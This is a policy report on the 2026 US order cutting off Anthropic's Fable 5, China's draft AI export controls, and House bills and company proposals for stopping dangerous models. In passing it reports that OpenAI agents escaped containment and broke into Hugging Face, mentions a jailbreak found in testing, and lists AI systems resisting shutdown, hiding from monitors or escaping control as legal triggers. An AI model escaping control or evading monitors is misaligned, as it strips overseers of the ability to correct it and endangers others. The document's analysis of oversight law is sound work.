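### Reactions abroad

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary now at the Brookings Institution, counts 46 countries putting public money into some 135 projects to build their own AI. He thinks the order gave these plans new energy.

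The count shows how widespread the ambition is, but not how much of it the order caused. A government doesn't plan and fund a national AI project in two weeks, and Kerry says the ambitions had been "smoldering" for years. Before the order, foreign diplomats had complained to him that Anthropic first offered Mythos only to American organizations.

Kerry compares the episode with the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was running the Commerce Department. President Obama assured Americans that one of the NSA's surveillance programs did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Many foreign customers started looking for other suppliers, and the European Union's top court later struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Lutnick's order likewise separated people with a right to live permanently in the United States from nearly everybody else.

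The comparison with the Snowden affair is useful mainly as a warning about timing, because the affair's worst effects took years to appear. The lack of measurable damage by December 2026 therefore isn't very reassuring. But the surveillance was a lasting program, while the order ended in less than three weeks. A German company could reasonably decide to keep Claude and arrange a backup.

Use of Chinese models rose sharply in June on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, and the Chinese models took several of the top places in its ranking. But Axios links the rise to customers trying to spend less on AI, not to the order. Use of cheap Chinese models would probably have risen that month even if Fable 5 had stayed online.

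TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model, running on its own machines, to respond to the July break-in. A serious company will therefore rely on such a model in an emergency, but the June order doesn't necessarily explain the choice, since Fable 5 had been back since July 1. Officials can't have a model switched off overnight when a company runs it itself, an advantage Anthropic's customers may now value more.

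### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement No. 48, would add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal came from the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry. Twenty-three of the technologies concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The rest are in solar power and biomedicine.

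China would ban exports of 14 technologies across the three fields and restrict exports of the other 26. The banned technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve the military, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

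The public had until November 15 to comment. In the meantime, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, even if a transfer has already begun. This applies when they sell a technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. This power is a little like the one behind Lutnick's letter, but it can only require registration.

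The draft is clearer than the June order on the two questions that caused the most trouble in the American case. It excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. It covers hosting a restricted model on overseas servers but not accessing one through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A software engineer in Munich could therefore keep sending questions to a model in Shanghai, whereas Lutnick stopped her from doing so with Fable 5. She could also keep using any Chinese model whose weights are already public, so the draft would do little to restrict access to the main foreign alternatives to American AI.

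No public evidence links China's draft export controls to the June order. Chinese officials call the draft routine and say it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. They would probably say that in any case, and AsiaOne describes the proposal as part of China's competition with Washington. But years of American chip controls are enough to explain that competition without Anthropic. The draft also covers solar panels and gene therapy, which have nothing to do with Fable 5, and a government copying Lutnick probably wouldn't have exempted API access. Beijing probably would have proposed controls on AI without the order, though the order may have made them easier to defend.

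## What rules could replace case-by-case pressure?

Two bills in the House of Representatives would let officials stop a dangerous AI model under written rules and let the developer appeal. Only one, the FRONTIER Act, would restrict the kind of export letter that Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026, and Commerce could probably get around that restriction. Neither bill had become law by early December. AI companies and outside groups have also made proposals, and some critics oppose giving officials the power to stop models at all.

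### What a rule has to settle

The House members who wrote to Commerce about the June order included the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Five weeks later each of them introduced one of the two bills. Anyone who writes a rule for stopping a model has to answer at least these questions:

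- What has to happen before officials can act? A broad trigger lets them respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but it also lets them act on a minor jailbreak.
- Who decides, and does that official have to listen to people who have tested the model?
- What evidence do officials need, and does the developer get to see it?
- How much time does the developer get to fix the problem first?
- When does the order end if nobody does anything?
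- Who can overturn the order, and can they do it before the order ends?
- Would a competitor with the same flaw get the same order?

These rules depend on one another. Court review is little help if it takes six months and the order lasts only 18 days. An expiry date also does little to limit an order if officials can reissue it the next day.

### Two bills for stopping a model

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Homeland Security secretary, acting through the head of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that sell access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. They would also have to maintain a working way to shut their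 systems down.

The secretary could give an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. In a covered incident, a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides something from a monitor, escapes its developer's control, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

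The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the power to the Commerce secretary, who could act before anyone was harmed. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold the Biden administration used in its AI Diffusion Rule. The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". Roughly, this is a serious danger that the model will contribute to killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon (including a cyber weapon), committing an attack or crime without real human oversight, or evading control.

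| Question | June letter | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Risk that foreign military spies get the model | An incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Commerce secretary, after consulting a new undersecretary |
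| Evidence | Almost none given | A determination, later reported to Congress | A preliminary basis at first, then a written finding |
| Notice | 90 minutes, by the company side's account | None required | A chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time |
| Duration | No end date | No end date | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Review | Very limited | Reconsideration within five days of a petition, and the D.C. Circuit | A hearing decided within 30 days; ordinary court review only of a final order |
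| Treatment of rivals | No standard | Same size thresholds for all | Same computing threshold for all |
| Top civil penalty | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, per violation | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act has the better procedure on paper, but it would give the decision to the secretary who signed the June letter. He would have to consult an undersecretary for AI security, whom he appoints, but could ignore the advice. He would have to support a final order with a technical assessment only if he had published test methods. The bill doesn't require him to publish any, so he could avoid the assessment by not doing so.

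The new office might also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint. The bill creates the undersecretary's job in a list of definitions and provides no general budget for the office. This matters because Commerce's existing testing center, CAISI, is too small for decisions of this kind.

Neither bill requires the secretary to treat similar cases the same way. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's main defense in June, that other models could do the same things, might not count. The bill disregards information that the public can get in a similar form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so a Chinese model finding the same flaws wouldn't qualify. The text still leaves room for Anthropic to argue that help any customer can get from GPT-5.5 is "publicly available", a phrase the bill uses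 in its definition of dangerous assistance.

Most of the FRONTIER Act is about disclosing risk. Before or at release, a developer would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, with redactions for security and trade secrets. The biggest developers would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, who would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was harmed. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that officials would learn a lot under this bill but could act only on large events.

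These provisions come from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists no power to block a model. The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year and block state laws on AI development for three years. It would also order a study of how the government pressures AI companies over content, which is its closest provision to the problem of informal requests. Commerce sent its letter eight days after the draft came out, and the July bill included emergency orders.

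### June 12 under the two bills

If the AI Kill Switch Act had been law on June 12, Homeland Security probably couldn't have ordered anything. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak during testing, the model did what its user asked, and nobody was hurt. A government lawyer might call a jailbreak a loss of control, but that definition also excludes structured testing. Officials would still have had to choose between continuing to negotiate and sending the export letter, which the bill would still allow.

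*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as an answer to the June episode, in which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". It also cites the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill fits the break-in better than the June episode, although OpenAI could argue that its agents were still taking part in a structured test when they broke out.

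Under the FRONTIER Act, the same day would have gone differently:

1. Lutnick would have had to decide, at least provisionally, that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. One piece of exploit code is thin support for that, but he could have pointed to what a better jailbreak might unlock.
2. He would have had to let Anthropic respond and try to fix the flaw, or explain in writing why there wasn't time. The bill sets no minimum period, so he might have defended a 90-minute call.
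3. In the order, he would have had to describe the source of the danger, the conditions for lifting the order, and any fix that would remove the risk. He could have shut the models down for everybody, or blocked only certain uses such as writing exploits, and would have had no need to go through a rule about foreigners.
4. By June 15, four congressional committees would have had a copy with his preliminary reasons.
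5. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing until June 22. Commerce would have had to hand over the information it relied on and show that the evidence supported the order. The decision could have taken another 30 days. Anthropic could also have applied to have the order lifted, with an answer due in 14 days.
6. Unless Lutnick issued a final order, the shutdown would have ended by July 27.

The actual shutdown ended on June 30, nearly four weeks before that last date, so a provisional order under this bill could have kept Fable 5 offline for longer. During that time, a judge could have reviewed the order only if Anthropic raised a constitutional claim. This is a serious weakness in the bill, since a hosted product can lose a great deal in 45 days.

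Anthropic would mainly have gained an explanation. With written conditions for lifting the order, it could have started on the right fix that weekend instead of guessing what would satisfy officials. Lutnick would also have had to commit to a claim about mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and he might have hesitated to make one on the basis of Amazon's report.

### What the companies propose

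In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the government to have the power to block AI model releases. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI models to airplanes, which need technical testing before they can carry passengers. Outside testers would check any model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei leaves open whether the testers would be officials or licensed private firms, and the outline doesn't explain the hard part, how the protection would work.

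In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further. It would require developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing, and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would apply to models before release, which makes sense after an unreleased research model led the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

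According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, thinks this is close to useless. He had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

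OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30. Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Their suggested measure is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to cooperate but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

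Perplexity would be a poor trigger for an order like the one in June, because it measures general ability and the June dispute was about whether safeguards worked. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, writes that Congress already has a bill to deal with that.

### Who would write the rules, and who would gain?

David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He means that a leading company is shaping the rules to hold back competitors. In October he had objected to a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that treated any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier AI. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually "sweep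 in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks has a good point about the threshold, because computing gets cheaper and a startup will one day train a model of that size on an ordinary budget. The FRONTIER Act deals with this fairly well. Its threshold is ten times higher, officials can only raise it, and most of the expensive duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion or $10 billion on AI. The emergency power has no spending test, but it costs a startup nothing unless the startup receives an order.

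People who want more regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's company shouldn't set the speed of the race because it is winning. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Amodei replies that Anthropic supports regulation even though doing so draws accusations of regulatory capture. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that safety work needs time to catch up. Amodei is aware of the charge, but these points do little to answer it. A better reply is that a waiting period for the strongest models would hurt the leader most, which by Karpf's account is Anthropic. The government's secret framework also favors insiders already.

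Each company would still gain something:

- Anthropic warned investors that more government orders could damage its business, so an order with reasons and an expiry date would be worth a lot to it. It already has outside evaluators on its premises, which would make that requirement cheaper for it than for a company starting from nothing. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day the November plan came out, though one morning's trading proves little.
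- OpenAI could plan a launch around a known number instead of waiting for officials to approve its customers, as it did with GPT-5.6. It also chose the measure.
- Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains models, so it gains if more companies can train and release them freely. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

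Anthropic's 14-day wait is consistent with both views of its motives. It might sincerely want to slow down but hesitate to wait 90 days alone while OpenAI caught up, or it might be asking for a longer wait in law than it accepts for itself in order to burden its rivals. A bill's content is better evidence of regulatory capture than its supporters' motives.

### Proposals from outside the industry

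The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model for a short time. It wants Congress to grant that power openly and subject it to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, "regardless of the authority used". Export letters would then face the same limits as any new emergency order.

The override would be weak because the president could veto it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it, but has to pass a law. Congress could avoid this problem by making every order expire unless a new law extends it.

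The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes changes to the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. The director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the evaluations. These centers have the necessary clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organization does. This would take some time, but it would make it harder to favor a friendly company, and officials could start without a new law.

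A Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal comes closest to true licensing. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### The case against any licensing power

Free-market critics doubt that officials can know enough to decide which models are safe, and Amodei concedes in his June essay that regulators often lack the information they need. Officials also have a reason to say no, because they are blamed if a model they approved causes a disaster but seldom for the benefits people lose while waiting. A clear legal power is easier to use than a doubtful one like Commerce's in June, when the department had to worry that a court might rule against it. *The New Congress Has a Unique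 Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), written for the Cato Institute, calls for a light-touch law that deals with the main concerns without giving up innovation.

Open-source developers have a more practical objection. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a covered company to be able to stop its system from running and cut off its users, which nobody can do once people have downloaded the weights. When Homeland Security updates the bill's definitions, it would have to consider how a company distributes its weights, so it might exempt open models, but the bill doesn't guarantee an exemption. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model. It would bind the original developer and anyone knowingly acting with that developer, but it is unclear whether that includes an independent startup that has adapted the weights. An American order also would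 not remove Chinese models that people have already downloaded.

These objections are strong against a rule that every model needs approval before release, but weaker against an emergency power that expires, because Commerce can already use export letters. If Congress rejected both bills, officials would keep that power, which has fewer limits than either bill would impose.

### Would the export power survive?

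The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the "exclusive means" for any official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground, and the court would have to set a schedule within 10 days. This would be far better for Anthropic than current export law, which allows it only a nearly hopeless claim.

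But the rule depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick wrote in June about foreign military intelligence, not an imminent catastrophe. Commerce could use the same wording and argue that the FRONTIER Act didn't apply. Anthropic would answer that the real reason was the jailbreak, and Sacks's public statements would support that argument. Even so, an official who claimed a smaller danger would face fewer limits, which is backwards. Congress could fix this by applying the rule to any action that takes a model away from the general public, whatever the stated reason.

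The same section might also cover informal pressure, since it applies to actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's release. OpenAI could perhaps have used it to challenge the request to hold back GPT-5.6, but only if the company had been willing to sue.

| Proposal | New power to stop a model? | Effect on the export power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, after an incident | Leaves it in place |
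| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for up to 45 days at first | Bars its use on the ground of imminent catastrophe |
| Great American AI Act draft | None in the official summary | No limit in the official summary |
| Amodei's June outline | Yes, for four dangers | Does not mention it |
| Center for American Progress | Yes, temporarily | Adds disclosure, court review and possibly an override |
| Federation of American Scientists | No | Leaves it in place |

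Some lawmakers have wanted to widen the export power instead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) said that BIS lacked clear authority to control the transfer of AI systems, and the bill would have let it require licenses for them. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the power to hosted access. If Congress passed that act without the FRONTIER Act's limits, the government would have much stronger legal authority for its next letter and would not have to give better reasons than it gave for the last one.

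### The bills in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), and Lieu's bill was still in committee in late August (PolicyRisk, *AI Kill Switch Act*). Lieu said that month that Congress needed to pass his bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

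Democrats will then control both houses, which should help Lieu, who is in his party's House leadership. Saunders reports that the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that AI companies, not Congress, were responsible for making their products safe. Hearings on the June order also become more likely. But a Democratic majority may want federal rules that states can add to, and the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan had already drawn a good deal of criticism for the three-year ban on state laws in the earlier draft.

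*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan has so far found little support outside Anthropic. Londono expects members of the new Congress to want heavier regulation but points out that a bill has to survive a veto. That is a particular problem for the FRONTIER Act because it would limit Trump's own power, and he would have to sign it unless two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto.
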